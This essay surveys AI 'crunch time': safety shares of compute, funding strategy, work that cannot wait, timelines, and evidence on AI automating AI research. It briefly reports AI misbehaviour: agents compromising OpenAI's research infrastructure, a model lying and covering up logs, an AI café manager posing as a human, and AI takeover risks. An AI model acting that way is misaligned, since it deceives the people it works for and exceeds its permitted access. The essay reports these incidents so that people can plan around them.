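Anthropic has published figures showing that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing power in one week of July, and research led by AI took about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If 6 per cent of Cotra's 100,000 worked on safety, that would be 6,000, or 60 times her pessimistic figure. But computing power isn't the same as AI labour, one week may not be typical, and the company hasn't promised to maintain that share. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down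 together.

Other promises have weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic explains its change by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

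That is a reasonable argument against a unilateral pause, but a poor one against naming a share, because a company could make its commitment conditional on its competitors doing the same. A company might also say that it can't choose a number until it knows which safety methods will work. In Gan's model, a company loses little by committing to a fixed share early, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. Safety work often might do that, and this is probably the companies' best excuse for not committing. Many of their employees seem to want outside help. In a statement described in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, about 1,337 people asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They included senior staff from the main Western companies.

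### What a foundation would save

If the companies keep most of their AI labour for themselves, anyone else who wants to use it will have to buy it. Cotra, who worked at Coefficient Giving when she gave the interview, discussed with Wiblin whether it should keep billions of dollars ready to spend very quickly on computing power during crunch time. More than 80 per cent of its grant money was then going on salaries. Cotra thought that within a few years most of it might go on AI to do similar work.

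Cash may be the wrong thing to save, because everyone else will want computing power at the same time. Clark's newsletter cites an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the price of computing power could rise at least tenfold in the coming years. After a tenfold rise, a foundation with $2 billion in cash could buy only what $200 million buys today. If it had put half the money into investments that also rose tenfold, it would have $11 billion, enough to buy what $1.1 billion buys today.

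Cotra suggests holding shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia, or in other public companies that depend on AI. A foundation could even own chips, rent them out in normal times and take them back for crunch time. A crash in these shares would do less harm to a fund for AI labour than to one meant for new laws, since computing power would probably be cheaper too. Share prices don't perfectly track the price of computing power, because a chipmaker can lose business to a competitor while chips in general stay scarce.

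The foundation also has to approve the spending in time. At Coefficient Giving, a junior employee usually found a possible grant and persuaded a manager, who then persuaded someone more senior, and so on through two to four layers. If four layers took three weeks each, a decision would take nearly a quarter of a 12-month window. And nobody would want a junior employee to decide where to spend a billion dollars. Cotra thought the foundation would need a different process, but didn't know what it should look like.

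Fear of looking foolish could delay spending further. Wiblin imagined a donor who sees early signs of an intelligence explosion but hesitates, because the signs might be a false alarm and the donor would have wasted $10 billion. Cotra found this very plausible. She also worried that AI might transform mathematics and safety research while remaining bad at grantmaking. Grantmakers would then have no gut feeling that it was time to spend, even though they should be spending heavily in the fields where AI was already good.

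To prepare, she would have the foundation separately track its spending on AI for its grantees and check whether that share of its spending is rising as fast as AI's abilities. She would also have someone keep testing which parts of the grantees' work AI can do. If AI becomes very good at mathematics, for instance, the foundation could start funding more mathematical safety research straight away. It would then have made some large purchases of AI labour before it had to make a huge one.

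### When the best models aren't for sale

Even a rich and decisive foundation may not be able to buy the AI it needs. A company that is well ahead could keep its best model secret, use it to build a better one, and sell the public something only slightly better than its competitors' products. Or it might sell access to its best model, but only at a very high price, because it couldn't use the computing power it sold for its own research. Owning chips would give the foundation computing power, but it would still need an AI company's permission to run the company's latest model on them.

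Cotra expects the best models to be on sale when the window opens, because competition between companies that are a month apart should force them to sell and their investors will want revenue. She is much less sure about what happens later, because the feedback loop turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A one-month lead puts a company about 6 per cent ahead if AI's ability doubles every year, but makes it twice as capable as its nearest rival if ability doubles every month. The company would then have much less need to sell.

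This is a reason to spend a good part of the money early in the window, even though later models would do more per dollar. It is also a reason to negotiate access in advance. Cotra mentions that a foundation with its own chips might have to make such deals, and it would have most to offer while several companies still wanted its business. A contract might not hold if one company pulled far ahead and decided that power mattered more than its customers.

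## Work that cannot wait for crunch time

Negotiating access to the best AI models is one job that people can't leave until crunch time. To find others, Cotra suggests asking what AI will be comparatively worst at when crunch time comes, and doing that now.

The word "comparatively" matters, because by then AI may be better than people at nearly everything. If AI can write a policy paper a thousand times as fast as a person but can build a warehouse only twice as fast, people should spend the years before crunch time building the warehouse. They should also start early on anything that takes years no matter who does it.

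### Stockpiles, treaties and red tape

Cotra's clearest example in the 80,000 Hours interview is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. By the time AI can help someone design a dangerous virus, it may still be little help in building and filling warehouses. Starting early has a cost that the test leaves out, since masks and vaccines expire and have to be replaced if crunch time comes late.

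Ideas also take time to spread. Cotra thinks it takes years before officials naturally think of options like a US–China treaty to slow AI and to use much of the computing power on safety problems. Until then, they may not ask AI to work out the details. Plan A could be useful for this reason even if neither government adopts it.

Governments also need to be able to use AI themselves. Cotra worries that many small rules make this harder for them than for companies, and that regulators will end up with much worse tools than the companies they regulate. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best publicly available models in March 2025. Governments could relax their purchasing rules, agree confidentiality terms with AI companies, and start training staff.

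Better software won't remove every delay. In 2020, a key meeting about approving the Pfizer vaccine in the US took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. An AI that read all the trial data in a minute wouldn't have shortened the notice period, so somebody has to change rules like this in advance.

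### Why not leave the rest to superintelligence?

One argument for working only on alignment is that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve all the other problems for us.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some chances to act will disappear before superintelligence can help. They accept that other work can wait. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until that happens.

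A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Nobody else could then use superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later.

Most of the people in charge during crunch time will have been chosen years earlier by voters and company boards, and they may have little time to learn what they need to know. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the past century's technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If events sped up tenfold as well, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

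AI researchers currently have influence that they will soon lose. They could jointly refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. This threat will be much weaker once AI can do their jobs, which is when Cotra's crunch time begins, so they have to use it before then.

Some agreements are also easier to reach while nobody knows who will win, because the winner will have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything.

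But the opportunity may fade gradually. Suppose each country's benefit is the square root of its share. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, both countries gain from any deal that gives it between 64 and 96 per cent. If its chance rises to 99 per cent, it will give up no more than about 2 per cent. A country that is falling behind should therefore want a deal early. It also needs a way to enforce the deal afterwards, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

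### Rules for space resources

Work on rules for using space cannot wait for crunch time, even though nobody is mining asteroids yet. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and a country with a temporary lead in AI could use resources in space to become permanently dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* adds that a free-for-all would reward whoever raced fastest, even if they wasted a great deal.

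In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements about space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty, has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Anyone who doesn't influence the next agreements may not get another chance before an intelligence explosion.

They suggest rules that would apply only if needed. For example, a treaty could require United Nations approval for claims on space resources, but only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Governments would give up very little today by agreeing to this. A treaty could also require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Few governments are likely to oppose this while nobody is planning such a mission.

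Nobody has to decide yet how to divide up the stars. A temporary rule would let people decide later, with AI's help.

A country on the verge of dominance might ignore the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a clear breach would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that rapid growth on Earth might give one country a decisive advantage before it went to space, in which case the treaty would protect much less. Still, the work seems worth the time of a few specialists, because the rules would impose little burden and there are few space-law experts to persuade.

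### "Which questions can't we punt?"

Researchers also have to choose which questions to study now and which to "punt", or leave for later. In February 2026 Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted *Which questions can't we punt?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord's main reason for waiting was that people see distant problems poorly, and the post adds that AI will eventually do far more research on strategy than people can now.

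The post focuses on the period before that happens, which it defines as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for such research reaches 100 times today's level. Its rough guess is that this will take five years, though it might be anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. Until then, researchers should assume that questions about superintelligence or space can wait unless there is a particular reason to start now.

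Designing laws for living alongside superintelligent AI can wait, but laws for managing weaker AI may be needed soon. Researchers also need to work out which of society's checks and balances will stop working as AI takes over more jobs, because they have to be repaired before that happens. Even for questions that can wait, the post recommends a quick first attempt at an answer, in case the decision to wait was wrong.

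One reader thought the argument was right but weaker than it looked. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 per cent chance that it will do hardly any. Work done today keeps less than 1 per cent of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value falls by about half. The topic may still be worth working on now, because one topic can easily be more than twice as good as another to begin with. At a 90 per cent chance of AI doing the work, the expected value falls to about a tenth.

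The reader then considered how to divide a field's effort, assuming that each doubling of work on a topic does about the same amount of good. If three topics are equally important, and the chances that AI will redo the work on them are zero, 50 per cent and 90 per cent, a field with 160 researchers should assign 100 to the first, 50 to the second and 10 to the third. Ten researchers is a good deal more than a quick first attempt at the third topic would need.

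A reply defending the post accepted the arithmetic but objected to treating the problem as a simple discount. It argued that work on a topic AI will probably redo matters almost entirely in the cases where AI help never arrives, so researchers should ask how much they could achieve in those cases. The table shows how the answer affects the value of the work, as a percentage of the value of the same work on a topic AI won't touch. The last two columns assume that work does three times or one third as much good if AI help doesn't come.

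| Chance that AI redoes the work | Simple discount | Three times as useful without AI help | One third as useful without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 151% | 17% |
| 90% | 11% | 31% | 4% |
| 99% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

The reply didn't identify which column was right. It predicted that cases without AI help would go considerably worse, which could make early work either more or less valuable. It suggested that the best use of effort might be making sure AI help arrives in time.

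They disagreed about how confident anyone could be that it would. According to the reply, 90 per cent was often too low. People living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would be much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. The reader answered that outsiders might not have access to the best AI, that AI might be good at engineering long before philosophy, and that people might need an answer early so they could spread the idea. These problems are specific and likely enough that 90 per cent seems a sensible upper limit for most topics.

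Other readers gave reasons to do some early work on topics that can wait. It's easier to hire people for a job you know how to do, and it may likewise be easier to hand research to AI when you know how to do it yourself. On AI welfare, early work might establish sensible norms that are easy to adopt before bad ones take hold. One reader pointed out that the whole argument is about strategy research, which is almost pure thinking, and that delaying work such as monitoring for new diseases is much riskier.

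*What would adults in the room know about AI risk* notes that people should answer some questions themselves, even if AI could answer them well. What sort of society they want to live in may be one such question. Forecasts of AI's ability can't settle which questions these are.

### Does early research add or multiply?

Early research could multiply what AI produces later, rather than be replaced by it as the reader's arithmetic assumes. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that this would happen because people direct AI much as a professor directs graduate students, and how much they get out of it depends on how well they can judge its work.

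One reader's experience with today's models fits this. The models usually give several convincing wrong answers before a correct one, so the reader gets useful answers only to questions they can almost answer already. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest AI could produce a persuasive but badly wrong safety assessment, because many tasks in alignment research are vague and hard to supervise.

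To see how much this matters, imagine that AI produces 1,000 results during a 12-month crunch, and that a small team could produce 40 beforehand. If the results simply add up, the team's work barely matters. But perhaps the team can use only the AI results it is able to judge, which is 5 per cent of them without the early research and 15 per cent with it. (The last two rows leave out the team's own 40 results.)

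| What happens in crunch time | Usable results without early research | Usable results with early research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results add up | 1,000 | 1,040 | 4% |
| The team can use only what it can judge | 50 | 150 | 200% |
| As above, but after six months better checking makes every result usable | 525 | 575 | 10% |

In the second row, early research triples the output. In the third row, most of that advantage disappears because the team's judgement limits progress for only half the time.

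One commenter expects something close to the third row. They think human supervision won't be the main limit for long, and would rather work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. In the example, better checking raises the total from 50 to 525 even without any early research. It would also help people working on every other problem.

A critic replied that nobody can say how much safer these methods make a system. Experts put the chance of AI catastrophe from 0.0001 to 99 per cent, and the critic argued that only basic research could narrow that range. The commenter answered that a company's safety team could at least compare two plans and say whether it was equally worried about both. That comparison is enough to choose between the plans, but it doesn't show that either is safe.

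So people should do some of both kinds of work, and how much of each depends partly on the type of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He hopes that a huge amount of this work will then help automate conceptual research, which is harder to judge. Early human effort is therefore probably more useful on concepts than on experiments that AI could soon run. The commenter who favours oversight also wants people to work on problems that a few years of effort could make manageable for AI, and gives the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center as an example.

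### Which timeline to plan for

How much of this work anyone should do also depends on how long they expect to have. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that a common case for planning around AI arriving very soon leaves out half of the calculation. People make that case because few others are prepared for such an early arrival and the danger of an AI takeover would be greater.

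The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover. Two researchers estimated that expected value for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated. A value of 1 would mean that a nearly ideal future was certain as long as AI didn't take over.

| AI research fully automated by | First researcher | Second researcher |
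|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both researchers put 2035 highest. If automation comes by 2027, the world has little time to prepare, and a handful of people are more likely to seize power in the US. If it comes by 2045, China is more likely to have a decisive lead, and both think extreme concentration of power is much more likely there.

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29 to 54 per cent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who can cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. If they think 2035 is three times as likely, they would need to cut the risk in the 2027 case by about four to five points.

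Forethought estimates the advantage of 2035 over the 2045 case at 58 to 93 per cent. The upper figure seems too high, because the first researcher's estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this lowers the upper figure to about 75 per cent. All of these numbers are uncertain, and the researchers say they might have ranked the dates differently if they had done the exercise on another day.

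Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, because they may be able to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more in that case. It also thinks funders should plan for dates nearer 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, and resources that grow by 10 to 25 per cent a year would be two to six times as large eight years later. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should in its view lean towards longer timelines, because the world is then more likely to avoid an AI takeover and so benefit from their work.

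A student and a senior engineer who agree on when crunch time will come can still make different choices. The engineer may do best to work on today's systems, while the student trains for the 2030s. But some work aimed at a later date may need to start now. Someone who wants a sympathetic senator in 2035 may need to support a candidate for state office today, and building up AI safety research in China could take just as long.

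### Now, later or both

| Kind of work | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines | Now | Building and filling warehouses could take longer than crunch time lasts |
| Making a US–China agreement a familiar idea | Now | Officials may need years to start taking it seriously |
| Removing obstacles to governments' use of AI | Now | Changing rules and training staff is slow, and officials will need AI's help at once |
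| Promises to share power after the race | Now | The leader will offer less as it becomes surer of winning |
| Joint action by AI researchers | Now | They lose their influence once AI can do their jobs |
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Later | AI may soon do it much faster |
| Laws for living alongside superintelligence | Later | People will know more about what they need, and AI can help write them |
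| Space resources | Both | The next treaty may last for decades, but dividing up the stars can wait |
| Alignment research | Both | People need concepts and checking methods early, and AI can run many of the experiments later |
| AI welfare | Both | Early norms may last, but detailed company policies can wait |

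## Whether crunch time has begun

The year 2026 was a good test of whether people can recognise crunch time as it happens. AI companies published a lot about how AI was changing their own research, but well-informed people still disagreed about whether crunch time had begun.

### What Cotra wanted companies to publish

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra tried to work out what outsiders would have to see to know that an intelligence explosion had begun. She proposed several indicators:

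- The best benchmark scores of any model a company has, including unreleased ones, published on a fixed schedule such as every three months.
- The share of changes to a company's code that AI mostly wrote and AI also mostly reviewed.
- Controlled trials of how much AI speeds people up. A company could give a new tool to some teams before others and compare them.
- How fast a company's researchers are discovering new insights.

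Cotra is more interested in who reviews a company's code than in the percentage written by AI, which executives often announce. If people still have to approve everything, research can't go much faster than they work. Her second indicator would show how much authority a company has handed over to AI.

She also wants companies to report their worst cases of AI misbehaviour, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs.

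### Why benchmarks run out

Benchmark scores usually stay low for a while, climb quickly and then flatten out near 100 per cent, at which point researchers write a harder test and the pattern repeats. Cotra didn't think a perfect score on every benchmark available in 2025 would show that an AI could take over the world, so she doubts that benchmarks alone will lead anyone to sound the alarm.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems and where Cotra now works, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. It estimates the length of the tasks that AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing, based on how long they would take a human professional. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded in July, that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. But the measure still requires long enough tasks. By July the best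 models could often do work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of standard tasks hard enough to test them.

Whether AI seems to have overtaken office workers or to be far behind them also depends heavily on the benchmark. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined professional tasks, AI graders preferred the human expert's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which involves a month of work based on thousands of messy files, the same model fully completed only about 3 per cent of tasks.

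### Secrecy and the disclosure laws

If a company reports its scores only when it releases a model, outsiders may be seeing scores for a model much weaker than the one already doing research inside the company. Rumours do get out. Cotra thinks AI safety people in San Francisco have benefited from knowing company staff socially, but she doubts that a rumour from a party can persuade officials in Washington or Brussels to do anything that requires major sacrifices.

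She would rather companies published their figures than sent them privately to a government office, where 10 or even 50 staff might struggle to interpret them quickly. She imagines the alarm as a society-wide argument, like the weeks of debate that ended Joe Biden's 2024 campaign. It would help if a well-known sceptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, could look at the data and publicly change his mind.

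Companies have reasons to keep these figures private. If research is going unusually fast, competitors will try to copy it, and if it is going slowly, investors will be disappointed. A third party could publish a combined figure for the industry, but there are so few leading companies that people might guess each one's figures.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns about such risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires published safety plans and gives companies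 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither law makes a company publish how much AI is speeding up its research, so for now outsiders mostly depend on what companies volunteer. California's summaries of internal risks come closest to requiring this, but they go to a state office. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls on companies to publish information about the automation of their research so that outside experts can analyse the trends.

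### Trials with programmers

The best-designed study of speed-up comes from outside the AI companies. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work through 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

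This was a small trial with tools from early 2025, and Cotra didn't expect the slowdown to last. According to the AI Futures Project, a later METR study found that AI made programmers 4% to 20% faster. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

That problem will get worse as AI improves, since fewer good programmers will agree to work without it. Cotra's idea of giving new tools to some teams first would partly avoid the problem, because the other teams could keep using the older tools.

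The 2025 trial is also a reason to be careful with surveys. The programmers overestimated their speed with AI, relative to their speed without it, by a factor of about 1.5. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. If they overestimated by the same factor, the real figure would be about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same error in a different company with much better AI, but this calculation gives some idea of how far off a survey could be.

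In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. He also cites a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI multiplies the labour going into AI research as a whole by 1.7. Estimates of the speed-up in coding alone range from almost nothing to fourfold.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Wiblin goes through Anthropic's figures in detail, and at first they look dramatic. By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80 per cent of the code the company merged, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier.

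But coding is only one part of AI research. Suppose it takes up half of a researcher's time. If AI makes coding 20 times as fast and changes nothing else, the researcher finishes projects 1.9 times as fast. Even if coding became instant, the researcher would be only twice as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, the other half of the job would have to speed up too.

Anthropic also tested whether AI could choose what to research. When its researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, Mythos suggested a better one 64 per cent of the time. Looking only at apparent mistakes makes people easier to beat. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, Mythos had a better idea just 20 per cent of the time, and AI was also the judge. Improving on one in five good decisions would still be very useful.

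Anthropic's internal index of AI ability appeared to show the start of an explosion when Mythos arrived, with about six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months the rate returned to normal, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos being much larger than its predecessors, perhaps five times the size. Anyone who had declared crunch time because of that one jump would probably have been wrong about its cause.

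In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The report also includes the kind of incident disclosure Cotra asked for. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

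OpenAI estimated in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents had completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed about three quarters of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

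These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to give to agents, so they probably overstate how much of all research AI could do. They may understate how fast AI is improving, if researchers now hand over harder tasks than they did in March. In September OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. It also said that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did, and that overall progress would probably speed up less than its measures of activity.

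A steady rise in the success rate could still have a sudden effect. Suppose a project requires five tasks in a row to succeed, each as hard as the ones in OpenAI's figures, with no help or retries. The last row below assumes the odds of success keep growing at the same rate until OpenAI's target date.

| Date | Success on one task | Success on all five |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 0.06% |
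| October 2026 | 46% | 2% |
| March 2028 | about 92% | about 65% |

Someone who tracks single tasks sees the figure double twice in two years. Someone who tracks whole projects sees almost nothing happen until the end of 2026, and then sees AI become able to do most of them. (Real failures aren't independent. METR's rule of thumb is that when AI succeeds at half of a set of tasks, there is about a third that it never manages at all, however often it tries.)

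### Google's two answers

A Google DeepMind report, covered by the technology news site Decrypt in October 2026, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed an unusually good score for one of its Gemini 4 models to more computing power and investment.

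A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term usually means AI building its own successors, but the article uses it in a much weaker sense, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug those successors.

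These two statements could both be true. Suppose that without AI, Google's progress would have slowed to 80 per cent of its previous rate as the easy ideas ran out, and that AI made it 25 per cent faster than that. AI would then be a major factor even though the rate of progress hadn't changed.

An AI researcher gave Wiblin a similar example, saying that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Over that decade, better tools had only kept the field moving at roughly the same speed. So AI doing a lot of the research doesn't show that an explosion has begun. A measure like Google's index is more informative, as long as it isn't close to its ceiling and people account for how much more computing power the company is using.

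### "Arguably here now"

In April 2026 Nathan Labenz republished Cotra's interview with a new introduction in *It's Crunch Time*, an episode of his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He told listeners that crunch time was "arguably here now" and that anyone waiting for AI to get serious should stop waiting.

Labenz gave two main reasons. One was Mythos, which had reportedly found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The other was Cotra's 5 March article, "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", which reported that some of her January predictions for the year were already starting to come true. Cotra had come third out of more than 400 people in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, so her mistake is some evidence that AI was moving faster than careful people expected. It doesn't show that AI had taken over AI research, which is how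 she defines the start of crunch time.

Christiano, who had argued for slow takeoff in 2018, wrote in March that there were enough signs that a relatively fast takeoff could start very soon. In the passage Wiblin quotes, Christiano says there are no longer any strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon, and that "we are flying blind". This is a more modest claim than Labenz's. Without those indicators, it is harder to rule out that crunch time is close, but their absence isn't evidence that it has begun.

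Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, goes further than Labenz and thinks we are in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. One of his examples is an AI system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in the theory of quantum computing, by the third day of its run. A proof-checking program accepted the result, but people still had to work out what it meant.

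Wiblin is more cautious. In July he said he would be shocked if AI research were fully automated in 2026, but could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He also thinks it could take until the mid-2030s. AI still struggled with messy work that gives little feedback. For example, an AI manager at a café in Stockholm had run its bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and had twice pretended to be a human employee while applying for an alcohol licence. Nobody knows how much of AI research involves this kind of work. Ord's *Broad Timelines* also urges caution, more generally, because the evidence can't pin down the date.

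### Whether automation would start an explosion

People also disagree about what would happen after AI automated the research. Wiblin gives reasons to doubt that progress would speed up radically. Researchers need computer chips to run experiments, and a company that could suddenly run a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips. Anthropic has already grown from tens of research staff to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. Wiblin thinks replacing all of them with AI might only double the rate of progress, or might multiply it by 10 or 20.

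The length of crunch time depends on how much AI speeds up progress. Suppose going from full automation to superintelligence would take ten years at today's rate of progress. If progress becomes ten times as fast, people have one year. If it becomes only twice as fast, they have five. In that case AI would still reach Cotra's starting point, but what followed would be more like a long busy period, and most plans for a 12-month emergency would suit it badly.

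### Forecasts for automated coding

The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, called the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They moved their dates slightly earlier in August, when the group last updated its forecasts. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would reach the milestone by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

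In August the group also published a simple way to estimate the date. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the gain over working without it is 1. Kokotajlo assumes that this gain doubles every five months and that the milestone comes when programmers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The table applies this method to the estimates of today's speed-up. The last column uses a doubling time of three and a half months, which is roughly what Anthropic's staff surveys suggest when adjusted for the unusually large Mythos jump.

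| Speed-up in August 2026 | Milestone if the gain doubles every 5 months | Milestone if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times (low end of METR's later study) | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 times (high end) | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's survey) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are three years apart, even though every row assumes the same kind of growth. A good trial inside one of the leading companies could rule out several of these dates. The forecasters also found that two other methods, based on company revenue and on METR's task lengths, gave dates similar to Kokotajlo's. That is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

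Automated coding wouldn't necessarily start Cotra's crunch time. A company could stop needing programmers and still rely on people to decide which experiments to run.

### Facts, definitions or thresholds

Most of the disagreement about whether crunch time has already begun comes from people using different definitions.

| What has to happen | Who uses this test | Had it happened by December 2026? |
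|---|---|---|
| Discoveries come faster than people can understand them | Clark | Clark thinks so |
| AI can dramatically speed up AI research, but people can still control it | Labenz | Arguable |
| A company would give up its programmers before its AI | AI Futures Project | Not yet, with median forecasts between 2028 and 2030 |
| AI does all or nearly all AI research | Cotra | Not on any published evidence |

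Clark and Cotra could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether crunch time has begun. On Cotra's test, the public evidence is fairly clear that it hasn't. Agents at OpenAI failed to finish more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks alone in October, and people at Google were still involved in most code changes. A company might have an undisclosed system that meets the test, but that system would have to be far ahead of anything in these reports.

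Labenz's test depends on what counts as "dramatically", which could mean anything from 50 per cent faster to ten times as fast. It also depends on how much AI has sped up research, which nobody has measured well. Labenz is right by most people's standards if AI has made research four times as productive, but he is early if it has made programmers 1.2 times as fast and overall progress hasn't changed.

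The disagreement about what comes next is mostly about facts. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't reconcile Wiblin's doubts about computing power with Kokotajlo's forecasts. That will take more evidence about whether AI can speed up research with a limited number of chips.

Important decisions might already be bunching together, which none of these tests directly measures. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called that month for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly discussing how to limit the pace of AI. So a policy adviser could reasonably treat 2026 as crunch time while a foundation saving to buy AI labour decides it is too early.

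### Raising effort in steps

A planner who can't tell whether crunch time has begun can decide in advance to spend part of their reserve each time a published measure passes a certain level. The levels and amounts below are illustrative.

| Published sign | Share of the reserve to spend |
|---|---|
| Agents at a leading company complete half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | 10% |
| A controlled trial finds that AI makes research staff at least twice as productive | 20% |
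| A company's index of AI ability rises at twice its earlier rate for two readings in a row, and extra computing power doesn't explain it | 30% |
| A leading company reports that AI does nearly all of its AI research | 40% |

If its recent trend continued, OpenAI's success rate passed 50 per cent in November 2026, so the first payment may already be due. It would make sense to spend it on things that will be useful even if the success rate is a misleading sign, such as a drill, a faster process for approving grants, or a first large purchase of AI labour.

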